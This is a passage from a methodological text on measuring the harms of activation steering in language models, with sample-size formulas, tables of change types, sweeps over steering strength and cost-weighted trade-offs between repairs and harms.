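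Sheng and colleagues followed a similar rule when comparing their learned correction with a simple scripted one. They would call the two equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference lay within 5 points of zero. One measure met that condition and another did not, so they reported "no difference detected" rather than equivalence.

The number of control inputs needed depends on how often unsteered runs disagree. If steering is in fact harmless, a one-sided 95% test has an 80% chance of passing it when

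n ≈ d · (2.49 / margin)²

where d is the share of inputs on which two runs disagree. In the example, d is 4%, so a 2-point margin requires about 620 inputs and a 1-point margin about 2,500. If steering really does half as much harm as the margin allows, the test needs roughly four times as many.

When chance changes are very rare, a test may find no harms at all. The highest harm rate u that n harmless results allow, again at one-sided 95% confidence, comes from

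(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05

| Inputs with no harms | Highest harm rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The first row matches Li and Li's result on Qwen3-8B, where the gate acted on only six correct decisions. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes about 300 inputs with no harms, or about 475 with one. These must be separate inputs. Running six inputs fifty times each is not equivalent to running 300, because repeated runs of the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

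### What kind of change it was

A harm rate counts every loss equally, although some matter far more than others. Suppose the question is when and where Marie Curie was born, and the unsteered answer is "In Warsaw, on 7 November 1867".

| Kind of change | Steered output | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | In Kraków, on 7 November 1867 | A check for correctness |
| Abstention | I don't know | A separate count of withheld answers |
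| Lost detail | In Warsaw, in 1867 | A check of each fact in the original answer |
| Rewording | Her birthplace was Warsaw and her birth date 7 November 1867 | A comparison of the texts |
| Thinner margin | The same text, but with the probability of "Warsaw" down from 99% to 80% | Token probabilities or repeated sampling |

Lost detail is easy to miss because everything that remains is true. Huang gives the example of two systems that edit drafts to match retrieved evidence. On drafts answering questions from Natural Questions, the first system raised a score for how well the evidence supports the draft by 12.9 points, and the second raised it by 8.0. But the first fully preserved the meaning of only 16% of the drafts, compared with 90% for the second.

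Rewording is usually harmless, so it is worth reporting mainly as a warning about the grader. A smaller margin matters mainly when the model samples its tokens. With sampling, "Warsaw" in the last row of the table goes from failing once in 100 attempts to once in five.

Repeated sampling can also identify questions with thin margins before any steering. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times at a low temperature on 12,032 exam questions and found 5,604 on which the score never changed. The other questions included 86% of those whose scores changed in a heavily compressed version of the model. These other questions would make a sensitive control set, but their harm rate would overstate the rate on ordinary questions.

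Free-text outputs can also fail to finish. Raj discarded 12 of 288 sets of outputs because at least one output in each did not finish within the 4,096-token limit. All 12 were from Llama 3.1 under steering. Multiple-choice controls cannot reveal this problem, and researchers who discard unfinished outputs before scoring should report how many there were.

### Testing several strengths

Chance losses should stay about the same as the steering strength increases, while real damage usually grows. Here are two possible outcomes for the 500 control inputs, where a strength of 1 is the one the researcher plans to use:

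| Strength | Right answers lost, real damage | Right answers lost, mostly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 25 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 70 | 22 |

The two outcomes are identical at the planned strength but differ when the strength is doubled. Doubling also causes errors on some inputs where the margin had only shrunk, so it is worth testing strengths above the one intended for use.

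The loss may not grow steadily with steering strength. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered the sentiment, toxicity, readability and topic of summaries at strengths from −5 to 5. When they steered the sentiment of Llama 8B's summaries, the match with reference summaries stayed stable between −1.5 and 1.5 and fell steadily outside that range. Steering towards toxicity caused a sharp fall beyond a strength of 1. A small loss at the planned strength is more worrying if a steep fall begins just above that strength.

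Braun and colleagues also found that as steering strength increased, the models invented facts that suited the steered attribute before they started repeating words. A check for fluent text would therefore pass some settings that had already made the summaries less faithful. Sentiment steering produced more invented facts than readability steering, and larger models withstood strong steering better.

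A strength of 1 can have very different effects on different models. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), one method needed strengths more than 20 times smaller on LLaMA-3.2-3B than on two other models. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the unsteered activations, which makes the strengths easier to compare.

Choosing the best result from a sweep brings back the selection problem, this time for settings instead of questions. For each model, behaviour and direction, Raj chose the strength with the largest benefit that passed a loss limit of 1, 3 or 5 points on three benchmarks. In effect, this was a non-inferiority test. Raj then repeated the tests on new questions:

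| Loss limit | Nonzero settings chosen | Kept both the benefit and the loss limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Most of the settings chosen under the strictest limit failed, although 23 of the 24 kept their effect on the target behaviour. Some probably did too much damage, but Raj notes that the small size of the test may also have caused failures. The benchmarks had at most 1,500 new questions each. If 5% of the answers changed, with equal numbers of gains and losses, the uncertainty alone would be about one point. A harmless setting would then fail each benchmark about half the time, and it had to pass all three.

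A result that looks good at only one strength is also suspect. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) found that some methods' effects vary irregularly with strength, so it prefers settings where nearby strengths do nearly as well. The same rule makes sense for harm. If steering makes few right answers wrong at one strength but more at the strengths on either side, the low figure is probably due to chance.

### Weighing harms by their cost

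Requiring zero harm would rule out almost any change to a model, including a move to another type of GPU. A more useful question is whether the repairs are worth more than the harms. If a repair is worth G, a harm costs L and the model's accuracy before steering is a, steering pays when

(1 − a) · repair · G > a · harm · L

At 90% accuracy, a repair rate of 20% and a harm rate of 1% give 20 repairs and 9 harms per 1,000 requests. Steering is worthwhile if the damage from one harm is less than 2.2 times the benefit of one repair. New errors may well do more damage than old ones, because users are less likely to look for them.

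The calculation can also include the different kinds of change. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 10 units, a withheld answer 2 and a lost detail 1, and that steering has these effects on 1,000 requests, after allowing for chance changes:

| | Before | After | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 59 | 1,000 | 590 |
| Withheld | 0 | 57 | 0 | 114 |
| Right, with a detail missing | 0 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
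| Fully right | 900 | 839 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 1,000 | **1,000** | **749** |

Accuracy falls from 90.0% to 88.4%, even if answers with a missing detail count as right. This would be a loss on an ordinary benchmark, but the total penalty falls by a quarter because steering prevents many confident errors. Steering might suit a system that gives medical advice. In a trivia game, where the penalty for a wrong answer might be only 3 units, the total would rise from 300 to 336 and steering would not be worth using.

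The harm rate in this calculation should allow for uncertainty. In the table, 9 of the 59 wrong answers were right before steering. If the test can't rule out 27 such answers, the cost could be as high as 929, but steering would still be better than the 1,000 without it. If each wrong answer cost 5 units, steering would save 46 units if it spoiled 9 answers but lose 44 if it spoiled 27, so the researcher would need more control inputs before deciding.
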